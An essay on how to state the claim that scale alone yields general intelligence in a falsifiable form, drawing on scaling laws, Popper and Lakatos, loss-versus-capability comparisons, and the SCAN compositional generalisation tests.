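# Designing falsification tests for the claim that scale alone produces general intelligence

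## The claim that scale is enough, and what falsification means

The scaling hypothesis is the view that intelligence comes from applying simple, general learning methods at large enough scale. If it is right, engineers don't have to work out how reasoning, language or planning operate and then program each one. They need a learning method that keeps improving with more computing power and data, and the money to pay for both. Few AI researchers believed this before 2020. The large AI companies now spend as though it were at least roughly true, while a number of well-known scientists maintain that systems built by scaling alone will lack something necessary for intelligence, though they disagree about what is missing.

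The dispute has lasted partly because the two sides rarely say what observation would change their minds. Identifying such an observation requires knowing exactly what people are scaling and what improves when they do.

### Networks, loss and power laws

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI announced in May 2020, has 175 billion of them. The network takes in text as numbers, multiplies and adds those numbers through many layers, and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The parameters start out random, so the first predictions are worthless. A training program then compares each prediction with the token that really came next, calculates which direction to move each parameter to make that token more probable, and shifts them all slightly that way. It repeats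 this over an enormous body of text, the training data. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a model.

Loss measures how wrong a model's predictions are. For a language model, it is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token. With base-2 logarithms, the loss on a token is one bit if the model gave the correct token a probability of one half, two bits if it gave one quarter, and zero if it was certain. Researchers measure loss on text kept out of the training data so that memorising does not help.

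A power law connects two quantities when multiplying one by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor. Gwern's *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), an essay by a pseudonymous independent writer that gave the view its best-known statement, contains a usable example. The curve for GPT-3 and its smaller siblings is loss = 2.57 × C^(−0.048), where C is training compute in petaflop/s-days (a million billion operations a second, kept up for a day). GPT-3 took about 3,640 of these. Putting larger values into the formula gives:

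| Training compute | Predicted loss |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 1.73 |
| 10 times GPT-3 | 1.55 |
| 100 times GPT-3 | 1.39 |
| 1,000 times GPT-3 | 1.24 |

Each tenfold increase in compute removes about a tenth of the remaining loss, and the third increase requires a hundred times as much additional compute as the first. Whether this is encouraging depends on how fast compute gets cheaper and how much a reduction of that size is worth.

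Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had published curves of this kind in January 2020, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They found that loss fell as a power law in parameters, data and compute, as long as neither of the other two ran short. GPT-3 tested whether the trend would continue. Gwern had expected the curve to start bending before 100 billion parameters, but it did not. Kaplan's group had advised putting most of any extra compute into more parameters. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained over 400 models and concluded that parameters and data should instead grow in equal proportion. Their model Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens of text, beat DeepMind's own Gopher, which had four times as many parameters and had used about the same compute. Loss still followed a power law, but the advice people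 had drawn from it was wrong. Judging "scale" by parameter count alone is also misleading for the models that came after.

These laws forecast loss and contain no term for skill. In 2020, Gwern wrote that he knew of no one who had predicted quantitatively that GPT-3's new abilities would appear where they did, and that he did not know what still larger models would learn. He estimated that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, but he seems to have compared a figure in bits with one in nats. In the same unit, the drop is closer to a quarter. If so, a fairly modest fall in loss accompanied the step from a model that wrote passable paragraphs to one that could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, and it looks even harder to guess how much skill a given drop in loss will bring.

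### Pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference compute

Everything so far concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Until about 2024, most people used "scaling" to mean scaling pretraining. Compute now also goes to two other places.

In reinforcement learning the model attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and the training program shifts the parameters towards whatever scored well. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, a 2026 survey by the AI news site Transformer, reports that the scores at first came mostly from people rewarding answers they liked, but increasingly come from automatic checks on tasks with clear right answers, such as code and mathematical proofs. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, explained why this takes so much compute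 in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. The model may take thousands of steps before it gets a single score, so it learns little per attempt. Sutskever also said that companies were by then using more compute on reinforcement learning than on pretraining, though he based this only on what people said on Twitter.

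Inference compute is compute spent while the model answers, for example on a long chain of reasoning. OpenAI's o1 models of September 2024 combined it with reinforcement learning, which taught them to use extra thinking time well. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one capability index, found that the best models have since gained 14 points a year on that index, compared with 6 for models without this kind of reasoning. People who believe scale is enough can read this as scaling along a new axis, while doubters can reply that someone had to invent that axis. Both readings fit the result, which suggests that the claim is hard to test.

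### The believers in their own words

The usual starting point is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a two-page essay by Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. The essay draws on the history of chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each field, researchers first built in what they knew about the subject, which helped only for a while. The breakthrough came from people who used general methods with far more computation. The program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had spent their careers encoding chess knowledge. Sutton attributes this pattern to computation getting cheaper over any period slightly longer than a typical research project. He names search and learning as two methods that seem to scale without limit.

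Four fields in which this happened are too few to establish a general law, and Sutton chose them because it happened there. He also says nothing about language models, but near the end he writes that he wants agents that can "discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered". A network trained on the written record of human discoveries arguably contains what we have discovered rather than discovering as we do.

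Gwern's essay of the following year presents a bolder, strong form of the hypothesis, in which once someone has found an architecture that scales, ever larger networks will develop ever more sophisticated behaviour because that is the easiest way to do well on all the tasks and data. He credits this form to Sutskever, Dario Amodei and others then at OpenAI. He contrasts it with a weak form, which he attributes to DeepMind, in which researchers must still find the right algorithm for each part of the mind and scale the parts.

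Why should predicting text produce intelligence at all? Gwern's answer goes by stages, with loss measured in bits per character:

- A model that guesses blindly needs 8 bits for each character. Learning which letters are common, and how often a space turns up, brings this down to about 5.
- Learning which words exist, with their spelling and punctuation, gets it to 3 or 4, and learning which words keep company with which gets it below 3.
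- Around 2 bits, sentences start to make sense. From here on every gain is small and expensive. A model that always matches "she" to a woman's name, where a cruder one guesses, saves less than 0.02 bits per character.
- People doing the same guessing task reach about 0.7, which in 2020 was more than 0.4 bits better than the models.

He thinks everything interesting lies in that last gap. By then the model has learned the easy regularities, and its remaining errors come where the next word depends on knowing that water in a freezer turns to ice, or who at the dinner table is deceiving whom. To close the gap, a model would have to get these cases right, and there are too many to memorise. Sutskever made the same point to Patel in March 2023, arguing that a model can get really good at guessing the next token only by understanding "the underlying reality" that produced it.

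The argument applies only to a model that has reached human-level loss, and it leaves open whether any affordable model will. Gwern knew this, and wrote that the thesis had always struck him as "an argument admitting neither confutation nor conviction". Training might need more text than exists, the model might go on absorbing surface facts indefinitely, or the architecture might reach a limit. Loss is also an average over all the text, so a model can lower it by getting better at predicting gossip and forum slang, while the rare passages that require real reasoning barely affect it.

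Transformer also describes two direct tests of the step from prediction to understanding, with mixed results. In 2022 researchers trained a small GPT only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, and found that its internal activity represented the board, which it had never seen. In a later study a network learned to predict turn-by-turn driving directions in New York almost without error, yet its implicit street map was full of impossible routes. Good prediction therefore doesn't always come with a correct model of the world. Gwern could still reply that the second network's small remaining error reflects what it had failed to learn about the streets.

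He deserves credit for publishing a scorecard of his own forecasts, which few participants on either side have done. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022) he made predictions for the following two years, and in 2025 he added verdicts. He had expected the big companies to be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their models, and he marks this as his most important error. He had also expected that scale alone would make image models immune to adversarial examples, which are pictures altered slightly to fool them. He judges this "not yet proven" because researchers dropped the subject.

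Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, restated the view in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, writing that AI systems get predictably better at practically every measurable cognitive skill as developers add compute and training tasks. A 2020 version of the claim would not have mentioned training tasks. Adding them broadens the claim to include reinforcement learning, which involves a good deal of human choice about what to train on.

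### The doubters, and where they stand now

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus gives the plainest objection in *An AI rumor you won't want to miss*, a post from around November 2024. He says that scaling laws are "merely empirical generalizations" that held while fresh data and compute were plentiful, and that nobody ever had a principled argument that scaling would fix false statements or bad reasoning. The first claim is correct. He also suspected that pure scaling had already reached diminishing returns. The Epoch figures neither confirm nor refute this suspicion, because progress sped up afterwards, but through a change of method.

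Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, thinks language models predict the wrong thing. He argues that a system that has to reproduce every word or pixel spends its effort on detail, when it should predict an abstract summary of what happens next and learn from the results of its own actions. He left Meta in 2025, and Transformer reports that his company AMI Labs has raised over a billion dollars to build such "world models". François Chollet, who devised the ARC puzzles, objects to how intelligence is measured. He defines it as efficiency in acquiring new skills, so skill gained from vast training data is little evidence of intelligence. In 2025 he co-founded a laboratory, Ndea, to pursue a different method. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in September 2025 that robots will not become dexterous by watching videos, because the data leave out touch.

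Sutton is one of two doubters whose earlier views had been among the strongest support for the scaling claim. He told Patel in September 2025 that language models imitate what people say, have no goals of their own, and cannot learn from the consequences of what they do. His view has changed less than this suggests, because "The Bitter Lesson" (2019) already called for AI agents that can make discoveries themselves rather than contain what people have discovered. He still expects general methods and computation to win, but he doubts that imitating text is the general method that will do so.

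Sutskever's case is more instructive because he has changed his position publicly. Even in 2023, while explaining why next-token prediction was so powerful, he thought it likely that "this exact paradigm" would not be the final form of general AI. In November 2025 he said that an age of scaling had run from 2020 to 2025 and was now over, and he denied that a further hundredfold increase would transform everything, because models generalise "dramatically worse than people". He compared them to a student who has practised competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorised every technique, but who will have a worse career than a classmate who practised for 100 hours. Many headlines presented his remarks as a claim that scaling had failed. The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025) reports that he corrected this within days, saying that scaling would keep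 bringing improvements without stalling but that "something important" would still be missing.

Then in July 2026 NVIDIA (2026) announced an investment in his company and a tenfold increase in its compute. "We have research that is worthy of scaling up," Sutskever said. Outsiders cannot judge what the research is. According to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026), the company had released no notable models or papers at that point.

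The camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. LeCun and Sutskever both have large sums to spend on training, as does David Silver, who left DeepMind and raised over a billion dollars in April 2026 for systems that learn from experience without human data. Each plans to scale a method once he has the right one. Transformer reports that Demis Hassabis, who heads DeepMind, puts the chance that "one or two big ideas" are still missing at about half. These people disagree mostly about which method to scale and how much invention must come first. Whether scale is enough depends on whether the claim is about loss alone, one fixed recipe, or the whole current line of work.

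### What it takes to refute a claim

The philosopher Karl Popper proposed in 1934 that a theory is scientific only if it rules out some possible observations, a property he called falsifiability. Favourable cases are easy to find for a vague enough theory, and no number of them proves a general law, but one observation that the theory rules out is enough to contradict it. Popper held that a good theory makes risky predictions, and that a theory is more informative the more it rules out.

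The claim that enough compute will produce general intelligence can't be falsified as stated. It asserts only that some sufficient amount exists, and Popper pointed out that bare claims of existence can't be refuted, because the thing may always lie beyond where anyone has looked. If a model disappoints, a proponent can always say it was too small. The opposite claim, that no amount of compute will produce general intelligence, is falsifiable because a single success would refute it. This difference comes from the logical form of the two claims and is not evidence that the doubters are right. Proponents can make their own claim falsifiable by naming an amount of compute.

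A failed test may still settle little. The physicist Pierre Duhem noticed in 1906 that nobody ever tests a hypothesis by itself, and the philosopher W. V. Quine later extended the point to knowledge in general. A prediction follows from the hypothesis together with auxiliary assumptions about the instruments, the conditions and so on. If the prediction fails, we can infer that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false, but we can't tell which by logic alone.

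GPT-3's poor arithmetic is a good example of a failure that can be blamed on an auxiliary assumption. The obvious conclusion in 2020 was that a text predictor cannot learn to calculate, but Gwern blamed the assumption that the model received numbers in a usable form. GPT-3 received its text in tokens, and the tokeniser split long numbers irregularly, so the same digit might be its own token in one sum and share a token with two others in the next. Anybody can test this explanation by feeding in the digits one at a time and seeing whether the score rises, so it is not the kind of excuse Popper objected to, which rescues a theory and has no consequences of its own. Doubters can make that kind of excuse too when a model passes, by saying that the answers were somewhere in the training data, so they should check whether they were.

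Imre Lakatos, Popper's colleague at the London School of Economics, thought it naive to expect scientists to drop a theory at its first failure, but he also thought it wrong to let them keep it regardless of the evidence. He suggested judging a series of theories, which he called a research programme, over time. A programme has a hard core, which its members will not give up, and a protective belt of auxiliary assumptions, which they adjust when predictions fail. Adjusting the belt is legitimate. The programme is progressive if the adjustments lead to new predictions and some of these come true, and degenerating if they only explain failures after the fact.

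In Lakatos's terms, the hard core of the scaling programme is that general learning methods plus scale are sufficient, and the protective belt includes the assumption that next-token prediction is the thing to scale. Pretraining was going to run short of text, as Sutskever had said in 2023 it one day would, and companies moved their compute to reinforcement learning and longer thinking. By Lakatos's criterion, this was a progressive step for the programme as a whole, because the gains had been predicted. In May 2022, more than two years before o1, Gwern wrote that letting models reason in an inner monologue was producing striking gains and that more would follow, and they did. The move can also be described as a retreat, and Sutskever himself was not sure it still counted as scaling ("I wouldn't even call it scaling"). It conceded that enlarging text prediction alone was not the best way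 forward, and a believer who claims the gains should accept that concession too.

Lakatos set no deadline for a research programme, which can degenerate for years and then recover. His criterion is therefore better for judging a programme's record than for designing one decisive experiment. The same criterion applies to people who doubt that scale is enough. Sutskever's claim about "something important" cannot be falsified until he, or someone who agrees with him, names a task that scaled-up models will keep failing.

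## Stating the claim so that it can fail

In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, the philosophers Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) split the hypothesis into a weak and a strong version and concluded that only one of them can be tested.

Their weak version is that loss on unseen data falls as a power law as training compute grows. Anyone with enough money can test this by training a larger model and checking whether its loss lies on the curve. If the loss levels off instead, the weak version is false. They accept the weak version but call it "uninteresting", because nobody would care about lower loss if it didn't bring more skill.

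Rushing and Gomez-Lavin's strong version of the claim is that new cognitive abilities appear as loss falls. It rests on what they call the compression hypothesis, the argument Sutskever made to Patel that predicting text well requires understanding whatever produced it. The name comes from the assumption that the most compact summary of the regularities in a body of text is a simulation of what produced them.

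They borrow two criteria for a new ability from Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues (2023). The ability must go sharply from almost undetectable to nearly perfect, and it must be hard to predict when this will happen. They object that if abilities arrive unpredictably, a tester cannot tell from the hypothesis which ability to look for or at what amount of compute. The hypothesis then claims only that larger models may have new abilities, which no result could contradict. They add that even a believer who named an ability might have no valid test for it. Different tests of understanding other minds give correlated results in apes, and there is an evolutionary reason to expect this. No comparable account exists for language models, so a high score on a human test may mean something else.

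### Does the argument work?

Even the weak version of the claim needs to be stated more carefully. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin put the exponent of the power law between −0.1 and −0.35. The exponent of GPT-3's compute curve is −0.048, so on a literal reading GPT-3 had refuted the weak version four years before their paper. Nobody would accept that conclusion. The range seems to come from a 2017 study of how error falls with the amount of training data, rather than with compute.

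A pure power law also has to fail eventually. It heads towards zero loss, but some of what people write is unpredictable even to a perfect reader (the digits of a stranger's phone number, say). Jordan Hoffmann's group at DeepMind therefore fitted a formula with a constant in it:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became. If proponents can raise E after seeing the results, they can explain away any flattening of the curve. The weak version is therefore falsifiable only if someone uses smaller runs to fix E in advance.

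The case against the strong version depends on unpredictability, but it's doubtful that believers in that version are committed to unpredictability. Gwern wrote in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that he didn't know what larger models would learn, but better forecasting could remove that ignorance without weakening the hypothesis. Schaeffer's group set out the two criteria to argue that many of the sudden jumps came from the way researchers scored the tests. If that is right, some abilities improve smoothly under a different score, and people can forecast them. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin use this finding as a further criticism of the strong version, but it weakens their main criticism.

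Without unpredictability, the strong version becomes a set of forecasts such as "a model with a loss of 1.4 on this text will solve 80% of these problems". Any of these forecasts can fail without refuting the strong version, because a believer can replace the failed forecast with one that specifies a lower loss. So the philosophers are right that the strong version was unfalsifiable as people usually stated it, though unpredictability is only part of the reason.

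### Three claims instead of two adjectives

Gwern uses "weak" and "strong" differently, for two rival research strategies that a laboratory has to choose between. The weak form is to invent the parts of a mind one by one, as he thought DeepMind would, and the strong form is to enlarge a single architecture. In Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, the strong version includes the weak one, since anyone who thinks falling loss brings new abilities also expects loss to fall. A researcher who professes only "the weak scaling hypothesis" could therefore mean that general intelligence needs a dozen more inventions, or merely that loss will keep falling.

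It is safer to name the claims after their content:

- The loss claim is that prediction error on unseen data falls along a power law as training compute grows.
- The fixed-recipe claim is that one stated architecture, training objective and kind of data, enlarged and otherwise unchanged, reaches human level in every cognitive skill within a stated budget.
- The open-recipe claim is that the present line of work, including reinforcement learning, more thinking time and ordinary engineering, gets there mainly by growing.

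Gwern's strong form of 2020 is closest to the fixed-recipe claim, though he named no budget. Dario Amodei's 2026 restatement, which adds training tasks, belongs with the open-recipe claim. Evidence can count against one claim without affecting another. If text prediction stopped improving while reinforcement learning kept producing new skills, that would count against the loss claim but not the open-recipe claim.

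### Budgets, dates and the mirror case

Consider the sentence "for every skill there is some amount of compute that yields it". In symbols, with s for a skill and C for an amount of compute:

for every s there exists a C such that C yields s

The claim that some amount of scale is enough to produce general intelligence is what Popper called a purely existential statement. No finite training run can refute it, because a larger one might succeed. Gwern worried that models might have to grow by "100 orders of magnitude", which nobody will ever try. A successful run can't prove the claim either, because there is always another skill to check.

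Naming a budget reverses the order of the two quantities: there is one stated C, say 10^27 operations, that yields every skill. Now a single skill that is still missing at 10^27 refutes the sentence. (GPT-3 used about 3 × 10^23, so this is roughly three thousand times as much.)

A claim that specifies only a compute budget may never be tested, because nobody may use that much compute. Adding a date settles when to check the result. The parties should also agree on what happens if nobody has funded the run by then, and the fair answer is usually to void the test. The date matters even more for the open-recipe claim, because there are endlessly many ways to use 10^27 operations. If one system fails, another might still succeed, so only a deadline can end the search.

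The opposite claim, that no language model will ever do X, can be refuted by one success but not confirmed by any number of failures. Anyone who said in 2020 that no language model would ever produce important new mathematics was wrong, at least if the models that have since done it count as language models. If a successful system used reinforcement learning and a proof checker, a doubter can say it was no longer a language model. Doubters therefore need to define their terms in advance as much as believers do.

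If the claim is written as a sentence that includes a budget and a date, believers and doubters can disagree about that same sentence, and running the test will show which side is wrong.

### Seven blanks

Such a sentence has seven blanks to fill.

- Recipe: the architecture, the training objective and the data. The boundaries are less obvious than they look. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a company might train its model to predict several tokens at once, or change how it splits text into tokens. Either could alter the measured loss, and people could argue for a long time about whether the recipe was still the same.
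- Quantity scaled: parameters, data, pretraining compute, reinforcement-learning compute or inference compute. "A hundred times more compute" is ambiguous without this. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, estimated from OpenAI's benchmark results that matching the gain from 100 times more inference compute typically takes 10,000 times more reinforcement-learning compute.
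- Budget: a number of operations that somebody with access can confirm. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports a disclosure by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, far below what outsiders had assumed. A test that relied on the outside estimates would have credited the results to compute that the company never spent.
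- Skill: a named ability and a test for it. When the claim covers every skill, doubters should choose, because one failure is all they need.
- Success level: how well, compared with which people, over how many attempts.
- Help allowed: tools, memory, worked examples, hints from people, and the amount of thinking per task.
- Date: when to look, and what counts as void.

The claim needs to be fully specified before any experiment starts, because the losing side will use anything left unspecified to explain away the result. Registering the final wording so that neither side can change it is a separate problem.

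### From a slogan to a sentence

Take the slogan "scale is all you need". For the loss claim it could become:

> By the end of 2028, transformers will be trained with 10^26 and 10^27 operations only to predict the next token of a named collection of text, with parameters and data growing in equal proportion. With no outside help, they will achieve a loss on unseen text within 1% of the curve (floor included) fitted beforehand to training runs of up to 10^25 operations.

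The skill here is prediction, and the success level is the 1% margin. With GPT-3's exponent and no floor, that margin is strict enough to detect a plateau, since loss that stopped falling at 10^25 FLOP would be about 12% above the prediction at 10^26. A floor shrinks the gap, so researchers should check the margin against the fitted curve before training the large model.

For the fixed-recipe claim a real skill has to go in. Learning an unfamiliar board game will serve as an illustration:

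> By the end of 2029, the same transformer, trained with 10^27 operations on the same data and objective, will win at least half its games against adult beginners at board games invented after its training text was collected. Both sides will have only the printed rules and the records of ten earlier games. The model will have no tools and may write at most 100,000 tokens of reasoning per move.

If the model loses, the fixed-recipe claim is false at that budget, because the claim covers every cognitive skill, including this one. If it wins, believers have answered only one objection, and doubters can choose another skill from the agreed list.

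The compute budget also determines how much data is needed. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, and Hoffmann's group trained Chinchilla on about 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, 10^27 operations means nearly 3 trillion parameters and 58 trillion tokens. A budget a hundred times larger would require 580 trillion tokens, which may be more usable text than exists. A proponent who specifies the larger budget will probably need machine-written text or many passes over the same text. Either changes the training recipe, so the claim has to allow for it from the start.

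The open-recipe claim needs a looser sentence with an extra condition:

> By the end of 2029, some system built on a text-trained neural network, using at most 10^28 operations for pretraining and reinforcement learning combined, will win at least half its games on the same terms. The only exceptions are that it may use general software tools and think for as long as its opponents do. Scaling up the best published recipe of December 2026 to the same budget will account for at least half of the improvement since then.

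The condition defines "mainly by growing". Half is an arbitrary share, but without some required share, any AI company's success would count as support for the claim. Measuring that share requires a comparison that holds the recipe fixed while compute grows, which may be the most expensive part of the test.

### What "alone" rules out

People who claim that scale alone is enough seldom say what "alone" excludes. Models released since GPT-4 show why this omission is serious. The blogger tmychow estimates in *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* that mid-2024 models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.6 were four to eight times smaller than GPT-4 and performed as well or better. Their developers had trained them on better text towards the end of the run, on machine-written examples of instructions, and on judgements by people and AI systems of which answers were better. None of this supports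 the fixed-recipe claim, and it doesn't obviously support the open-recipe claim either, though a smaller model can still have taken a lot of compute to train.

xAI's Grok 4 is a case in the other direction. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 was pretrained on more data than any earlier model, yet assessments did not put it markedly ahead of smaller rivals. Some people suspect that it lacked its competitors' improvements in method. That explanation is unconfirmed and concerns only one model, but the claim that AI becomes general "mainly by growing" would have to withstand results like this.

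The fixed-recipe claim most clearly excludes models trained with a new objective. For example, a model trained by reinforcement learning as well as prediction doesn't count, however large it is.

Data are harder to specify, because someone always decides what text to filter out and how much of each kind to keep. Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, gives adjusting the share of code in the training mix as an example of dull work that may still produce gains. The recipe blank should therefore state the filters and the proportions, since "web text" is too vague.

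Human feedback and training tasks can teach a model the skill being tested. Anthropic has thousands of environments for training its models by reinforcement learning, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). If a developer added a few hundred board games after reading the sentence above, a win would show only that practising board games improves play at board games. A workable rule for the open-recipe claim is to permit anything general and forbid anything made for the tested skill. This is close to Richard Sutton's distinction between general methods and built-in knowledge, and it is similarly hard to apply in some cases. For example, training on ten thousand assorted games might count as general training or as extensive practice for the test.

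The believer can fairly object that people use tools too. The simplest answer is to give the model and the people the same tools, and to exclude any program that could play the game by itself.

### Loss and skill, measured side by side

At the end of 2026, senior scientists at two AI companies disagreed in public about how far loss can be used to measure skill. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, with the loss in natural logarithms. A loss of 0.91 gives a perplexity of about 2.5, meaning that the model's average uncertainty equals that of a choice among 2.5 equally likely tokens. Pachocki prefers this measure because, in his view, most other techniques are only "harnessing" intelligence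 that comes from training a good predictor.

He also published OpenAI's own loss figures, though companies almost never release such data. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, fitted two straight lines to these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The lines show the loss of OpenAI's base models falling by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that.

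This chart doesn't test the loss claim, though it looks favorable, because it plots loss against date rather than training compute. Raschka said he would still love to see the same plot against compute. Loss could have fallen faster because OpenAI used more compute, found better methods, or trained on more code (the test text was code from OpenAI's own codebase). Only a drop caused by more compute would fall on the curve that the loss claim describes.

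Anthropic's chief science officer, the same Jared Kaplan whose group published the scaling curves of 2020, answered on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agreed that loss is an excellent research tool and useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But it leaves out reinforcement learning altogether. He set OpenAI's losses beside Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's capability index, and Faisal gives the numbers:

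| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The score rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, while the loss hardly changed. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four but scored 12 points lower than o3. Kaplan concluded that loss tends to set a lower limit on a model's abilities but not an upper limit.

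The same table also offers some support for pretraining. GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o by 10 points, with a lower loss and without o1's kind of reasoning. One pair of models can't show that the lower loss was responsible, but a larger comparison suggests that loss does matter. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Vladimir Ivanov fitted the capability scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models to the perplexity of the underlying base model and the release date. Together these explained 90% of the variation. At a fixed perplexity, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. So roughly half the pace of improvement would have remained if the base models had stopped getting better at prediction. Ivanov is unsure whether this applies to the leading companies' closed models, and the release date in his formula stands in for everything that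 changed over 18 months, including any drift towards training for the benchmarks.

The timing also differs. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration in its index to April 2024, when reasoning models and reinforcement learning were on the rise. OpenAI's loss began to fall faster almost two years later. The dates needn't match exactly, because the index covers the whole industry and the loss curve covers one company, but a gap that long suggests that loss is a poor proxy for skill.

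There are also theoretical reasons to keep them apart. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that if a compact transformer predicts some sequence accurately and confidently, it must get another sequence wrong with very low perplexity. The paper also finds that perplexity doesn't always select the more accurate of two models. It selects a model that has become more confident only if the model's accuracy has risen enough to match. Ivanov gives a more artificial example. A model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity, however capable it is otherwise, because it gives zero probability to something that does occur.

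Pachocki knew about much of this. Larsen and colleagues note that his own list of difficulties includes progress outside pretraining and the unknown floor. His forecast is harder to defend. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that a model with a loss of about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking mathematics, and that OpenAI expects "further transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.70, but the summary doesn't name those capabilities. The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky said nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss, in a reply quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026).

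Rushing and Gomez-Lavin made the same complaint two years earlier, but now there is money behind the forecast. OpenAI could answer it in one more sentence by naming a task that its model at 0.76 fails and predicting that a model at 0.69 will pass it with the same reinforcement learning and tools.

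## Combining known parts in new ways: the SCAN tests and their outcome

Two skeptics of neural networks, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, described a task of this kind in 1988, long before large networks existed. They observed that anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John", a property they called systematicity. They explained it by proposing that people hold a thought as parts joined by rules, so that "John" contributes the same meaning wherever it appears. Neural networks, they argued, only associate one thing with another, which does not guarantee that a network able to handle the first sentence can handle the second.

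This claim was about what happens inside a mind. In *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025) criticise nearly all later tests for looking only at behaviour. A network could give the right answers through a shortcut, or have the right structure inside and fail to use it.

A behavioural test also has to settle how new a new combination must be. Robert Hadley proposed three degrees in 1994:

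- A weakly systematic learner copes with new sentences if every word has already appeared in the same grammatical position. After "John loves Mary", "Jim loves John" and "Mary loves Jim", it can process "Mary loves John".
- A quasi-systematic learner can also do this when one sentence sits inside another.
- A strongly systematic learner copes with a word in a position where it has never met that word. Hadley thought this came closest to what people do.

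### Jumping twice

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, turned the argument into a test called SCAN, which became probably the most popular test of this ability. The network must translate 20,910 commands, written in a toy English of 13 words, into sequences of actions. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK. Anyone who has learned how "thrice" and "opposite left" modify "walk" can apply them to any other verb.

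Lake and Baroni used recurrent networks, which read a command one word at a time and were then the standard tool for machine translation. The networks started from random parameters and learned from SCAN commands alone. The researchers tried 180 designs and varied which commands they kept back for the test:

| Commands kept back | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random fifth | 99.8% |
| Those needing 24 to 48 actions (training stopped at 22) | 20.8% |
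| Every longer command containing "turn left" | 90.3% |
| Every longer command containing "jump" | 1.2% |

In the last two tests, the network saw the command often (in about a tenth of all training examples) but only on its own, and had to work out the combinations from other verbs. It scored 90.3% with "turn left" and 1.2% with "jump" because LTURN also occurs in the answers to commands like "walk left", so the network had practised using it in many places, whereas JUMP had only appeared alone.

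Some of the successes were odd too. One network that had mostly mastered "turn left" could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left". A person who understood the longer command would presumably understand the shorter one.

Lake and Baroni concluded that the networks could not extract systematic rules from their training data. The largest had two layers of 400 units, so the result doesn't show what a network millions of times bigger would do. They also conceded that the "jump" test may be too demanding, because the networks had no evidence that jumping is the same sort of thing as walking. One isolated example of "jump" is equally consistent with the word being a greeting. When they added eight longer commands with "jump" to the training set, accuracy on the rest rose to 38.3%, and with 32 it reached 88.4%. These networks did generalise, but their accuracy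 rose gradually, whereas a learner that had found the rule should have gone from zero to perfect accuracy at once.

Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018) soon criticised the test, arguing in *Jump to better conclusions* that a good SCAN score doesn't necessarily require strong generalisation. In the same year, João Loula, Baroni and Lake created a second version, in which every word is familiar from other combinations and only the arrangement ("jump around right") is new. Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019) report in *Compositionality decomposed* that this version gave considerably more evidence of generalisation, but that Loula, Baroni and Lake still concluded that the networks had not learned to compose.

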